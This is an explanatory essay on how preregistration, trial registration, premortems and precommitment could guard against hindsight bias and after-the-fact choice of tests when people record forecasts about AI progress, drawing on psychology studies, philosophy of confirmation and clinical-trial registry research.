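# Preregistration and precommitment as models for recording AI forecasts

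## Hindsight and the ways of fixing expectations in advance

Preregistration and precommitment both settle something before an outcome is known. A researcher who preregisters a study files a dated record of its hypotheses, methods or analyses before seeing the data. A person or organization that precommits to an action makes it harder to choose otherwise later. Medicine, psychology, economics and public policy have all tried such devices, largely to stop people from changing their account once they know the outcome. People who record what they expect of artificial intelligence (AI) have the same worry, so they have reason to ask which of these devices would help them.

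AI makes this worry more serious because it improves in steps, and people get used to each one. In *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote approvingly that after some initial shock most people were "pretty used to" the AI they had, and that amazement at a well-written paragraph soon gave way to wondering when the novel would come. He also invited readers to compare how a forecast of near-AGI by 2025 would have sounded in 2020 with what the five years had actually been like. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do.) That comparison is hard because it requires readers to know what they thought in 2020, and most of them never wrote it down. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity* that people are used to AI mainly in the sense that they have found ways to ignore it,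 but on either account hardly anyone is keeping track of what they used to expect.

Researchers have measured this kind of habituation to unusual weather. *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception*, a 2019 paper based on Twitter posts, traced how quickly people stop remarking on unusual heat and cold. According to Popular Science's *Like a boiling frog, humans quickly normalize extreme temperatures*, people judge a week's weather against roughly the last two to eight years, and after eight years of odd weather they no longer find it odd. Their posts on other subjects still turned gloomier in such weeks, which suggests that the weather still bothered them even though they had stopped noticing it. Experiments with 799 people, summarized by the NOMIS Foundation (2025), point to a partial remedy. Participants who saw yes-or-no data, such as whether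 a lake froze each winter, rated the impact of climate change about four-tenths of a standard deviation higher than participants who saw a continuous series, such as mean temperature. Climate data and AI forecasts are very different, but the result is some reason to record expectations as events that either happen or don't.

### Forecasts and how to settle them

A forecast is a statement about something not yet known that will turn out right or wrong. Forecasters usually attach a probability to it. A single outcome rarely refutes that probability, so rain on a day given a 20% chance of rain is only weak evidence against the forecast. Checking a forecaster's calibration takes many forecasts. If the forecaster is well calibrated, about 20% of the events they rated at 20% should happen.

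Many AI forecasts concern a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks on which developers score and compare AI systems. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) recounts that in mid-2021 the machine-learning professor Jacob Steinhardt ran a contest in which forecasters predicted future scores on two benchmarks: MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, and MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects. A benchmark makes a forecast easier to settle, but the forecast still needs resolution criteria, which are rules fixed in advance for deciding whether it came true. If someone predicted that an AI system would solve half the MATH problems within a year, the criteria would specify whether the system may use a calculator or try each problem a hundred times, whose report of the score counts, and what happens if nobody publishes one.

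Altman's essay says that 2027 "may see the arrival of robots that can do tasks in the real world," without defining what would count as success. Factory robots have done such tasks for decades, so he must have meant something more, but he doesn't specify which tasks, how reliably or how many robots. The sentence is fine as a description of a mood, but nobody could grade it as a forecast, partly because "may" is compatible with any outcome.

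### What happened to forecasts of Nixon's trips

President Richard Nixon visited Beijing in February 1972 and Moscow that May. *I Knew It Would Happen* (Fischhoff and Beyth, 1974) used the trips to test how well people remember their own predictions. Before a trip, students in three university classes in Jerusalem and Beersheba gave a probability to each of fifteen possible outcomes, such as Nixon meeting Mao at least once, or the United States and the Soviet Union agreeing to a joint space program. Nobody told the students that they would be asked about their predictions later.

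Some time after the trip, the researchers gave the students the same fifteen outcomes in a different order, so that no one could repeat a memorized sequence of answers. They asked the students to give the same probabilities as before or, if they couldn't remember them, the ones they would have given on the eve of the trip. A last questionnaire asked whether each event had occurred. This was lucky, because the students often disagreed with one another and with the press about what had happened, so Fischhoff and Beyth could compare each student's memory with what that student believed had happened.

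The researchers counted a student as showing the bias if more of the student's answers had shifted toward the believed outcome than away from it. About three-fourths of students remembered giving higher probabilities than they really had to events they believed had happened. Only 57% remembered giving lower probabilities than they really had to events they believed had not happened, which is too close to half to mean much. The bias seemed stronger after a longer delay. Among students who waited three to six months, 84% inflated their forecasts of events they thought had occurred, compared with 67% of those who waited two weeks. That difference falls just short of the usual standard of statistical significance, and some students counted twice in the longer-delay figure, once for each trip. The study also lost many participants. Only 53% of the original forecasters were in class for the second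 round, and the researchers had to pursue the others by mail.

These percentages count people and don't measure how far their memories moved. Fischhoff and Beyth also fitted a line to the typical remembered answer at each level of original forecast. On that line, a student who had given an event a 30% chance and then believed it had happened would remember having said about 65%. A student who believed it had not happened would remember about 26%. Some of the points behind the line rest on five or fewer judgments, so the 65% is a rough figure, but the difference between the two shifts is clear.

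As a result, the students remembered few surprises. Their original forecasts were well calibrated on the whole, except for events they had thought very unlikely. The students reported that 10% of the events they had rated at 0% had happened, as had 16% of those they had rated at 5%. But almost none of the events they remembered rating below 30% had happened. Fischhoff and Beyth pointed out that someone who said 30% and remembers 50% may resolve to be readier next time for events with a 50% chance, and then be surprised again by the next event with a 30% chance.

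The researchers also asked students who had never made a prediction what they would have said before the trips. Their reconstructions leaned toward the outcome about as often as the memories of students who had filled in the first questionnaire. The test is crude, since it has to use other students' median forecasts as the baseline, but it gave little sign that stating a prediction protects one's memory of it. All the students in the main groups had written their forecasts down, but the researchers kept the papers, so only the researchers could see how the students' memories had shifted.

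Later work helps explain why. Bernstein, Aßfalg and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Backward and Forward on Hindsight Bias*, report wide agreement that, in experiments like this one, the bias occurs only when people fail to retrieve their original answer. They then rebuild the answer from what they know now. Someone who guessed that a piano has 50 keys, and then learns that it has 88, may recall having guessed 80. Warning people about the bias and asking them to avoid it does not remove it, but people who have a record of their original answer don't need to rebuild it.

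The generality of the effect is less certain than its fame suggests. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists three attempts to repeat a separate set of experiments that Fischhoff published in 1975. One, with 890 participants, succeeded in 2021, and two failed, one of them from 2025. FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises* lists a successful replication, with 608 participants, of a related experiment from 1977. None of these replications repeats the Nixon study. The 1975 experiments also relied on a different task, in which people who know an outcome judge how likely it would have seemed without that knowledge, so the failures are only indirect evidence about how well people remember their own forecasts.

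### Three levels of hindsight bias

Hindsight bias is the tendency, once an outcome is known, to see it as more predictable than it was and to misremember one's own forecast accordingly. Roese and Vohs (2012), in *Hindsight Bias*, divide it into three levels. Suppose someone gave an AI system a 20% chance of passing a certain professional exam by a certain date, and it passed in time. If she recalls having said 50%, that is memory distortion ("I said it would happen"). If she thinks the amount of money and computing power behind the system made any other result impossible, that is inevitability ("It had to happen"). If she believes she personally saw it coming, that is foreseeability ("I knew it would happen"). Roese and Vohs arrange the levels in a hierarchy, with memory distortion at the bottom, but concede that the evidence for separating them is still sparse.

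A dated record is a written expectation whose date and wording others can check later. The division is still useful because such a record directly corrects only memory distortion. Our forecaster can look up her 20% and still feel that the result had to happen. She may even decide that she wrote 20% by mistake. Roese and Vohs trace the sense of inevitability to explanation. The better people can explain how an outcome came about, the more certain it seems to have been. They find that the most consistently effective remedy is to make people explain how things could have gone otherwise. Physicians who had to give a reason for each of several competing diagnoses showed less hindsight bias about the correct one, though they still showed some. Two or three alternatives are enough. People who struggle to think of more tend to take the difficulty as a sign that the alternatives were never plausible.

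Forecasters should still learn from outcomes. A forecaster is right to raise her estimate for the next exam after seeing the result of the last one. The error is to believe that she already knew, before the last exam, what its result taught her.

### Four failures

Post hoc rationalization is broader than hindsight bias. It means changing one's account of what one expected, or of what would count against that expectation, after seeing the outcome. People can do this by misremembering the forecast, as the students in the Nixon study did, by choosing the test after seeing the result, or by explaining away a failed forecast. Someone who avoids all three can still fail to act on the outcome.

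People can choose the test after seeing the result even if they remember their expectations accurately. In one version, called "hypothesizing after results are known" or HARKing, a scientist finds a pattern in the data and presents it as the hypothesis the study set out to test. *On “Confirmatory” Methodological Research in Statistics and Related Fields* points out that this can happen unintentionally and that hindsight bias is one cause. In p-hacking, a researcher tries several analyses and reports those that give a statistically significant result. AI forecasters face a similar temptation because the tests keep changing. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) describes how competition among developers soon makes benchmarks too easy or out of date. New ones then replace them. When the date arrives, a person who predicted "human-level mathematics" without naming a test may have several to choose from,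 only some of which AI systems have passed.

A forecaster can explain away a miss without changing the forecast or the test used to judge it. He admits what he said and what happened, but gives a reason why the miss should not count against him, such as that the event nearly occurred or that something outside his theory interfered. Political experts do this even when their predictions are on record. The habit is hard to police because such explanations are sometimes right.

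The space shuttle *Challenger* is the standard case of people failing to act on what they have seen. It broke apart 73 seconds after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) retell the case with AI companies in mind. In the years before the disaster, engineers had openly documented erosion in the O-rings that sealed the joints of the booster rockets. The erosion remained known and on record, but each safe return made the damage look more acceptable, until the people urging caution had to prove that a launch was unsafe. The day before the last flight, engineers from the contractor Morton Thiokol argued against launching in the cold, and managers overruled them.

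The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this process the normalization of deviance. Barkett and colleagues argue that AI companies are prone to it too, because each system they release without catastrophe makes stricter standards harder to argue for. They chose their historical cases from well-documented disasters, and acknowledge that such cases can show how the drift works but not how often it ends badly. The case is used here only to show that good records did not prevent the drift.

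### Four devices

Trial registration means entering a clinical trial and its main outcomes in a public database before enrolling patients. *L. Clinical Trials*, guidance from the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), states that journals should consider a trial only if its investigators registered it by the time the first patient consented to take part. Registration is meant to prevent researchers from choosing a test after seeing the result, and especially from outcome switching, which is reporting a different main outcome from the one registered without saying so.

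Preregistration extends the idea to other kinds of research and puts more weight on the analysis. Researchers specify the design and analysis beforehand, post the plan where others can find it, and report every analysis they planned. *Ensuring the quality and specificity of preregistrations* treats these as the key features of preregistration. The pre-analysis plan is the part that details how they will analyze the data. Preregistration, too, is meant mainly to stop researchers from choosing the test after they see the result, especially through p-hacking and HARKing.

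Advocates of preregistration often claim more for it. *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding*, for example, recommends it as a remedy for hindsight bias and forgetting. Blank, Kieslich and colleagues (2026) put the claim about hindsight bias to what they call its first empirical test in *Does preregistration protect against hindsight bias?*, and it failed. They surveyed 351 people presenting posters at scientific conferences and found that whether the presenters had preregistered was unrelated to how expected their results seemed to them afterwards. Rubin's *Preregistration and the Hindsight Bias* reports the correlation as −0.01. Blank and colleagues suspect that psychologists have overestimated how general hindsight bias is. However, the survey measured how presenters felt about their results and did not check their memories against a filed plan. It counts against the hope that filing a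 plan will change how its author feels later, but a reader can still open the file and see what the plan was.

A premortem is an exercise in which people imagine that a plan has already failed and write down why. In *Performing a Project Premortem*, the psychologist Klein (2007) distinguishes it from an ordinary critique because team members say what did go wrong rather than what might. It is meant mostly to help people act on what they have seen, because Klein expects those who have described a failure in advance to notice its early signs and to be less stubborn about a project they have invested in.

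Precommitment targets the same failure more directly. It usually relies on a threshold, an observation named in advance that is meant to trigger a stated action. For instance, an AI company might promise to hold back any system that scores above a certain level on a test of dangerous abilities. How firmly this promise binds the company depends on what the company would lose by breaking it and on who else has the power to hold the system back. If the company can relax the threshold when a system reaches it, with no one to object, the promise is little more than a dated record of an intention.

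## Why it might matter that a prediction came before the evidence

All four devices make people write something down before they know the outcome, and it isn't obvious why the order should matter. Suppose two people publish the same theory of AI progress, one before and one after the release of benchmark results that fit it. If support depends only on how well a theory fits the data, the results support the theory equally in both cases. Most people would still trust the person who published first more, and philosophers have long disagreed about whether they should.

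### Prediction and accommodation

Predictivism is the view that a theory gains more support from successfully predicting data than from accommodating it, which means being fitted to data already known. Choi, in *Preregistration and Predictivism*, draws on the old debate over this view to defend preregistration, but grants that dates alone are the wrong way to tell prediction from accommodation. Astronomers knew well before Einstein that Mercury's orbit drifts in a way that Newton's theory could not explain. General relativity accounted for the drift, and physicists took this as strong confirmation even though the data came first. Most philosophers in the debate therefore define prediction by whether the author used the data to build the theory. Einstein did not, so by this definition his theory predicted the drift.

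Suppose one scientist arrives at a theory by fitting two sets of data, and another arrives at the same theory by fitting only one of them. Under this definition, the remaining set seems to confirm the theory for the second scientist but not for the first, which is odd if confirmation is a relation between a theory and the evidence. The philosopher John Worrall responds by asking whether anyone needed the data to build the theory, regardless of what its author was thinking about.

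Strong predictivism is the view that prediction is better in itself. Ronald Giere defended a version on which facts already built into a hypothesis are no evidence for it, because they had no chance of refuting it. Choi reports that philosophers have mostly abandoned this view, although some advocates of preregistration still write as if they held it. Weak predictivism is the view that a successful prediction is a sign of something else worth knowing.

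Patrick Maher's version of weak predictivism suits forecasting best. Someone flips a coin 99 times and gets an irregular mix of heads and tails. Peter, who has not seen the flips, predicts all 99 correctly. Adel watches the flips and writes them down. Both then predict heads on the 100th flip. Their lists of 100 results are identical, but Peter's last prediction deserves far more confidence because his 99 correct predictions suggest that he has a reliable method. Adel's list shows only that he can copy results, so it gives no reason to put the chance of heads above one half. People who read AI forecasts usually want to know whom to believe about next year, and the date of a forecast helps them distinguish forecasters who predicted events from those who described them afterward.

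Marc Lange objected that the example depends on the tosses having no obvious pattern. If the coin had alternated between heads and tails throughout, most of us would believe Adel too, since anyone can see the pattern and extend it. The date of a forecast should therefore matter less when the forecast extends a plain trend than when it rests on separate claims about technology, business and politics.

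### How flexible choices produce false positives

By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant if data at least as extreme would turn up no more than 5% of the time when there is no real effect. A single test of a useless treatment therefore gives a false positive about 5% of the time, but only if the researcher would have run the same test whatever the data looked like.

Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) showed in *False-Positive Psychology* how quickly the false-positive rate climbs when a study leaves choices open, which they call "researcher degrees of freedom." They simulated 15,000 experiments on random data with no effect, tried several analyses, and counted how often at least one was significant. When a researcher could report either of two related outcome measures or their average, the rate rose from 5% to 9.5%. The option of also adding ten observations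 per group if the first result wasn't significant raised it to 14.4%. It reached 30.9% when the researcher could also adjust for gender or test whether the effect differed by gender, and 60.7% when they could run three versions of the treatment and drop one as well.

They then did it with real students. They reported that 20 undergraduates had listened to either the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" or an instrumental track, and that those who heard the Beatles were nearly a year and a half younger, according to their dates of birth. The difference was statistically significant. The short report was true, but they had left out that there were 34 students, a third song and about a dozen questions, and that they had checked the results after roughly every ten participants. They had also adjusted for the age of each student's father, and without that adjustment the effect was not significant.

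The 60.7% applies to a researcher who uses all four freedoms when there is no real effect. According to Replication Index's *Estimating the False Discovery Risk of Psychology Science* (2022), many later articles cited the paper to suggest that a large share of published findings in psychology are false. The simulation can't show that, because the share also depends on how often researchers use these freedoms and how many of their hypotheses are true.

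Gelman and Loken (2013) argue in *The garden of forking paths* that multiple comparisons can be a problem even when a researcher runs only one analysis. They imagine a study of whether Democrats do better on a mathematics problem about health care and Republicans on one about the military. If the pattern appears only among men, the researcher can explain that men are more ideological, and if it appears only among women, she can explain that women are more sensitive to context. She runs one sensible test of the pattern she sees and never feels that she is fishing for a result. But with different data she would have run a different test, and each of those possible tests was another chance of a false positive.

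Their real cases include two studies from the same journal in 2013, both relating women's behavior to the menstrual cycle. One team counted days 6 to 14 as the fertile period and compared them with all other days. The other compared days 7 to 14 with days 17 to 25 and left out the rest. Because either choice is defensible, a team could make it after seeing the data without noticing that it had chosen. *Preregistration is hard, and worthwhile* recommends preregistration to reduce flexibility that researchers don't notice. The plan has to be detailed to do this, since "we will compare fertile days with other days" would have allowed both analyses.

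### Twenty indicators

The same arithmetic applies to people who comment on AI. Suppose a commentator wrongly believes that AI is about to transform the economy, and she watches 20 indicators, such as benchmark scores, company revenues and job postings. If each indicator independently has a 10% chance of appearing to confirm her belief, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88%. On average, she will find two.

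Real indicators are correlated, which lowers the 88%. A single better model can raise a dozen benchmark scores at once, and a recession can move revenues and job postings together. If all 20 indicators always moved together, they would amount to one indicator and the chance would fall to 10%. If they formed four independent groups of five, with the indicators in each group always moving together, the chance would be 1 − 0.9^4, or about 34%. Simmons and colleagues similarly point out that a researcher who tries two outcome measures gets more false positives the less correlated the measures are.

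The commentator can restore the 10% by naming one indicator beforehand and counting only that one. This works no matter how the other 19 are correlated. She can still watch them and may learn a good deal from them, but she can't later present one of them as a test that her view passed.

### Severity

The commentator gains what the philosopher Deborah Mayo calls severity. A claim has passed a severe test if it would probably have failed had it been false. With one named indicator, the commentator's false belief would have failed 90% of the time. With 20 to choose from, it would have failed only 12% of the time, so passing is very weak evidence that the belief is true.

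Lakens (2019) argues in *The Value of Preregistration for Psychological Science* that the purpose of preregistration is to let other people judge how severe a test was. If researchers only wanted to avoid bias, a mental note of the plan would be enough, provided that they remembered it perfectly. Fischhoff and Beyth's study of students suggests that they wouldn't. Researchers write the plan down so that they can convince other people.

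Recording a prediction before the evidence arrives rules out the trick of the Texas sharpshooter, who fires at a barn and then paints the target around the holes. Lakens does not claim that preregistration also makes a test severe. If a forecaster registers that AI systems will score higher on some mathematics benchmark next year, and they do, the result is unimpressive because it was very likely anyway.

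Lakens also gives an example in which a reviewer changes her mind. A study fails to find the straight-line relationship that its authors had registered, but finds a curved one. The reviewer, who has unpublished data showing the same curve, readily believes the result. Then she opens the plan and the dataset and finds that the authors stopped collecting data earlier than planned, and that only one of the dataset's eight versions of the outcome measure gives the curve. She now thinks the claim has hardly been tested. Both judgments were reasonable, but she could reach the better one only because the authors had left a plan to compare with what they did.

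The idea of severity also helps identify cases where looking first does no harm. Error Statistics' *Preregistration has a socio-epistemological and a logical rationale* (2026), a post on Mayo's blog, gives the example of police who search an entire DNA database for a match to a sample from a crime scene. They have no suspect in mind and make a huge number of comparisons, but a match is still strong evidence if the test almost never matches the wrong person. Mayo once worked out what type of car had dented hers by looking for a tail fin that fitted the dent. AI indicators are seldom this specific. A rise in a company's revenue, for example, has many possible explanations.

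Some statisticians reject this way of thinking because they accept the likelihood principle, under which data bear on a hypothesis only through how probable it makes them compared with rival hypotheses. It then makes no difference whether the researcher thought of the hypothesis before or after seeing the data. Mayo replies that this measure of evidence can stay the same while the chance of being misled goes up.

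In the commentator's case, the two sides disagree less than they seem to. Suppose each indicator would have a 50% chance of looking like a confirmation if her view were true, and a 10% chance if it were false. A hit on the one indicator she named beforehand then favors her view by 5 to 1. Learning only that at least one of the 20 was a hit favors it by about 1.1 to 1, because that was likely either way. If a reader could see all 20 independent results, with two hits and 18 misses, they would count against her view by about 1,600 to 1. A reader who sees every result doesn't need to know when the predictions were made. But readers of AI commentary mostly see only the two hits, so they need to know how the commentator chose them, even if they accept the likelihood principle.

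### Whether good theory makes the date unnecessary

In *Is Preregistration Worthwhile?* (2020), Szollosi and colleagues argued that preregistration addresses the wrong problem. The value of a test depends on how well the statistical model matches the theory behind it, and if the match is poor, controlling false positives does little to help. They also doubt the more modest claim that writing a plan prompts people to think harder, since there is little reason to expect better theories as a result. In lecture slides, Lakens (2025) endorses the verdict that most criticism of preregistration is "half-baked," but that seems too harsh on this objection. General relativity, for example, left Einstein almost no room to adjust his prediction about Mercury's orbit, so a date on the prediction would have added little.

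But few theories are like that, and it takes skill and time to recognize one. SIPS's *Even those with strong theories should preregister their studies* (2025), the summary of a talk to psychologists interested in research methods, therefore replies that registering predictions helps strong theories get noticed, because hardly anyone can tell whether a theory is strong by inspecting it, but everyone can appreciate a correct prediction. Choi adds that in young sciences a convincing theoretical reason is too easy to find, as Gelman and Loken's two explanations for the men and the women illustrate. Theories of AI progress are at least as flexible. No accepted theory dictates which benchmark, date or measure of economic impact should count, so AI forecasters can't rely on theory to limit their choices.

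### Whether openness can replace the date

Rubin (2020), in *Does Preregistration Improve the Credibility of Research Findings?*, objects that readers can get what they need without preregistration. Preregistration lets readers compare what researchers did with what they had planned, which he calls historical transparency. He thinks readers should care more about how the analysis compares with the alternatives, planned or not. Researchers can enable that comparison by explaining their choices, publishing their data and materials, and showing whether the result holds under other reasonable analyses.

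Suppose researchers test whether jelly beans cause acne, try 20 colors and find a link only for green. If they conclude that jelly beans of some color cause acne, they have misled their readers, but anyone who opens the data will see the other 19 colors. The researchers could also have corrected for the number of tests by requiring significance at the 0.25% level instead of 5%. Similarly, our commentator could disclose all 20 indicators and count only movements with a 0.5% chance of occurring by luck. Her overall chance of a false confirmation would then be back under 10%, even if she had filed nothing in advance.

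Simmons and colleagues had already doubted that open data would be enough, because few readers will download a dataset and rerun the analysis, and a journal that lets authors leave a condition out of the article would presumably let them leave it out of the data too. Rubin answers that deleting data is fraud, and that a fraudulent researcher can also file a "plan" after seeing the results. This is a fair reply for laboratory science, but it works less well for AI commentary, where there is often no dataset. The commentator may have no record of the other 19 indicators, which she would have mentioned if they had gone her way.

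In a later article, *Preregistration does not improve the transparent evaluation of severity*, Rubin (2025) accepts that preregistration may help readers judge severity in Mayo's sense but denies that it helps with Karl Popper's. Popper measured severity by dividing the probability of the evidence given the hypothesis and background knowledge by its probability given background knowledge alone. If a theory makes an event 80% likely and background knowledge alone makes it 20% likely, the severity is 4, regardless of who chose the test or why.

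The formula does not depend on when the prediction was made, but someone has to estimate the 20%. Once the event has happened, readers must reconstruct how likely it seemed beforehand, and hindsight bias distorts that judgment. If they believe that everyone gave it 60%, the severity drops from 4 to about 1.3, and a bold forecast looks ordinary. So dated forecasts, including those of people who disagreed, are useful even on Popper's account.

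Rubin's other argument, which is harder to answer, is against letting researchers depart from a preregistration for good reasons, as advocates do when they call it "a plan, not a prison." If researchers can depart from the plan because of what they see in the data, Rubin argues, the rate of false positives rises by an unknown amount, and readers can no longer work out how severe the test was. Readers of an AI forecast face the same problem if the forecaster reserves the right to swap one benchmark for a "better" one.

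### Choosing the convenient test before registering it

A preregistered plan can favor a particular result even if researchers follow it exactly. Maziarz calls this "pre-hacking" in *Will preregistration solve the replication crisis?*, a 2026 conference paper. Experienced researchers often have a good idea which design will give the result they want, and they can register that design. A company can enroll only the patients most likely to benefit from its drug. It can also compare an old antihistamine, which dries the mouth, with a sugar pill. A placebo that also dried the mouth might produce a larger response and so make the drug look less effective. Neither choice needs to be dishonest, and the company makes both before any data exist.

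Maziarz also points out that honest plans can mislead when there are many of them. If 20 teams register the same test of a treatment that does nothing, on average one should get a false positive, and the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95^20, about 64%. In practice the designs will differ, because journals reward results that depart from earlier ones, and small changes in design can alter the results by more than chance alone would.

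A defender of preregistration can reply, following Lakens, that critics can inspect a registered design and object to the sugar pill. This is a good answer to the worry about a single soft test, but a much weaker one when researchers can select among many tests, because a reader who examines one plan can't tell how many others there were.

Forecasters can exploit both weaknesses. Someone who has heard that an unreleased model already passes a certain exam can file a forecast about that exam that looks bold. A less informed forecaster can file 20 forecasts, each with a 10% chance of coming true, and later cite only the hits, all of which will have genuine dates and exact wording. If the forecasts are independent, he has an 88% chance of at least one success, the same as the commentator who named nothing in advance. Charles Babbage described this method in 1830, in a passage that Lakens quotes.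 Babbage's "cook" makes a hundred observations and must be very unlucky if he cannot find fifteen or twenty fit to serve.

Choi gives an example of how convincing selective reporting can look. A researcher reports 20 coin flips that alternate perfectly between heads and tails. The plan called for 35 flips, and the full sequence has no such pattern. The researcher kept one flip from each unbroken run of heads or tails and dropped the others. A reader can discover the omission only because the plan gave the total. Likewise, a forecaster's correct predictions mean little without a complete list of the forecasts they filed.

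Even when each forecaster's list is complete, the problem of Maziarz's 20 teams remains. If 1,024 people each call ten coin flips at random, on average one of them will get all ten right, and that person's record will be complete, dated and honest. Luck can't explain Peter's 99 correct calls, because no crowd of guessers is large enough to produce them by chance, but it could explain the record of a commentator who became well known for three or four correct calls about AI.

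## Clinical trial registries

Medicine has tried for more than twenty years to compile complete public lists of what researchers set out to test. In September 2004, the editors of the ICMJE's eleven member journals announced that they would require trials to be registered before enrolling patients. *Clinical Trial Registration* (DeAngelis, Drazen and colleagues, 2004) explained that too many trials were going unreported. Researchers and journals preferred clear successes, and results that threatened financial interests were especially likely to stay hidden, so doctors were judging treatments on evidence skewed toward favorable results.

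Selective reporting can harm patients, as the case of the painkiller rofecoxib shows. Trinquart, Dunn and Bourgeois (2018) recount in *Registration of published randomized trials* that evidence linked the drug to heart attacks as early as 2000, but the main article on the drug's trial left out findings about cardiovascular safety. Rofecoxib stayed on the market until 2004.

### What researchers enter, and when

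The editors accepted any registry that was free for anyone to search, open to all researchers, and run by a nonprofit organization, and that had some way of ensuring its entries were valid. In 2004 the only one they knew of that qualified was the US National Library of Medicine's ClinicalTrials.gov. They now also accept the main registries in a network run by the World Health Organization (WHO).

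*Update on Trials Registration* (De Angelis, Drazen and colleagues, 2005), a follow-up statement, adopted a WHO list of 20 items that every entry must contain. These include the funders, the treatment and what it will be compared with, who may take part, the planned number of patients, and the outcomes. The primary outcome is the main result the trial is meant to measure, and secondary outcomes are the others that matter. The entry should also give the time of measurement, as in "blood pressure at 12 months," because researchers who measure at three, six and twelve months otherwise have three chances of a good result. The list has since grown to 24 items. A registry entry is still much shorter than the trial's protocol, the full plan, which also covers details such as when to stop the trial early.

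A registry entry can have every field filled in and still lack useful information. The editors complained in 2005 that some pharmaceutical companies had entered "investigational drug" instead of the drug's name. They announced that they would treat such entries as inadequate, and this is still ICMJE guidance.

Since 2007, the US Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act has required researchers to register most trials of FDA-regulated drugs and devices, but it gives them until 21 days after the first patient enrolls. According to a Columbia University comparison of the rules, the US National Institutes of Health applies the same deadline to every clinical trial it funds, whatever the treatment. A trial can therefore comply with the law and still be registered too late for the journals. Three weeks is seldom long enough for anyone to learn how a trial will turn out, which limits the harm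 from late registration.

The law and the journals also have different penalties. The National Law Review describes a case in which the FDA gave a company 30 days to correct a violation or face fines of up to $10,000 a day. The law governs what researchers must file with the registry, but it doesn't stop them from registering one primary outcome and presenting another in a medical journal. Policing that is mostly up to editors, who can refuse to publish the article.

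### Why the version history matters

Researchers can edit an entry after they register it. They often do so for good reasons, such as patients joining too slowly for the trial to measure what it was meant to. WHO-approved registries must therefore save a history of the changes, as Jones, Keil and colleagues (2015) point out in *Comparison of registered and published outcomes in randomized controlled trials*. Without that history, researchers could look at their results, pick the outcome that came out best, and edit the entry to match, and anyone who then compared the entry with the article would find no discrepancy. An AI forecast would have the same problem if its author could amend it without leaving the old wording visible.

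Changes to a trial's registered primary outcome are common. Researchers compared successive versions of the registry entries for 1,746 randomized trials at German university medical centers and found that the primary outcome had changed in 23% of them after the trial began. Most of these changes only added or removed detail, but in 8% of the trials the change added a primary outcome, dropped one, or swapped one with a secondary outcome. Some of these larger changes came after the results were published.

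The researchers also read the published articles for a random sample of 292 of these trials. In 41 of them (14%), the latest entry agreed with the article but earlier versions had differed, so a reader who checked only the latest version would have missed the change. Thirteen of the 41 had one of the larger changes. Of the 292 trials, 161 had some discrepancy, either between versions of the entry or between the entry and the article. Only two of the 161 articles mentioned it.

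The dates in a registry also need checking. In *Analysis of non-prospective trial registration in clinical trials submitted to The BMJ*, Blanco, Loder and colleagues (2026) took the date of each trial's first enrollment from the manuscript rather than the registry. Other researchers had noticed that authors who register late sometimes change the start date in the registry to a day after they registered, which makes the trial appear to have been registered on time.

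### Heart trials before and after 2000

It is harder to establish whether registration changes what researchers report. The most striking evidence comes from *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015), which reviewed 55 large trials that the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI) funded to test drugs and dietary supplements for cardiovascular disease. A significant benefit on the primary outcome appeared in 17 of the 30 trials published before 2000 (57%), but in only 2 of the 25 published later (8%). All of the later trials and none of the earlier ones were registered in ClinicalTrials.gov before their results came out.

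Kaplan and Irvin suspect that researchers were previously free to choose whichever outcome looked best. Nearly a quarter of the earlier articles never specified a primary outcome. Among the 25 later trials, 12 found a significant benefit on some cardiovascular measure other than the primary outcome, which researchers might have presented as the main result in earlier years. If none of those 12 trials is among the two successes, a free choice of outcome could have raised the later success rate to 14 in 25, or 56%, almost exactly the earlier rate.

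That is suggestive, but as Kaplan and Irvin acknowledge, a before-and-after comparison can't show that registration caused the drop. Every trial after 2000 was registered and no earlier one was, so anything else that changed around 2000 could also have caused it. Kaplan and Irvin found some alternative explanations unconvincing, such as tougher comparisons, since about the same share of trials tested the treatment against a placebo before and after 2000 (60% and 64%). But ordinary heart care had improved, which left new treatments less room to help. The NHLBI was also directly involved in nearly 80% of the later trials, whereas outside researchers had initiated most of the earlier ones.

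Another difficulty is that 18 of the 25 later trials in their tables started before 2000, the year ClinicalTrials.gov opened. The researchers registered these trials before publishing the results, but many of the trials had probably enrolled patients by then. The researchers would have chosen a primary outcome in the 1990s, under whatever rules the institute had at the time. Registering partway through a trial could still have stopped them from changing that outcome later, but this is a weaker test of registration than it appears from the headline numbers.

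A change in what the trials measured explains little of the drop in successes. By a rough count from the same tables, 16 of the 30 earlier trials but only 4 of the 25 later ones measured things like blood pressure or the narrowing of arteries, which are easier for a treatment to improve than survival. But among the trials that counted deaths, heart attacks and similar events, successes still fell from 7 of 14 to 1 of 21. The drop around 2000 was therefore real, and registration is a plausible part of the explanation.

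### How often the published outcome differs

Registration has not ended outcome switching. Jones and colleagues reviewed 27 studies that had compared trials' registered and published outcomes. In the median study, 31% of trials had a discrepancy in the primary outcome, and the middle half of the studies ranged from 17% to 45%.

Part of this spread depends on which version of the registry entry the studies used. Six studies compared articles with the outcome registered before the first patient enrolled, and their median was 41%. Eighteen used the entry as it stood when they looked it up, and their median was 26%. The two groups covered different trials, so the gap is only a rough measure, but it is what one would expect if trial investigators often edit their entries to match their articles.

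Not all of these discrepancies are outcome switching, in the sense of a change that the authors concealed. Some involve only the time of measurement. In the studies that gave details, a median of 13% of trials had introduced a primary outcome that appeared nowhere in the registry. When researchers could tell whether a change favored a statistically significant result, it did so about half the time. Often they couldn't tell, because they didn't have results for the abandoned outcome. In the median study, 15% of registry entries left the primary outcome unclear or undefined.

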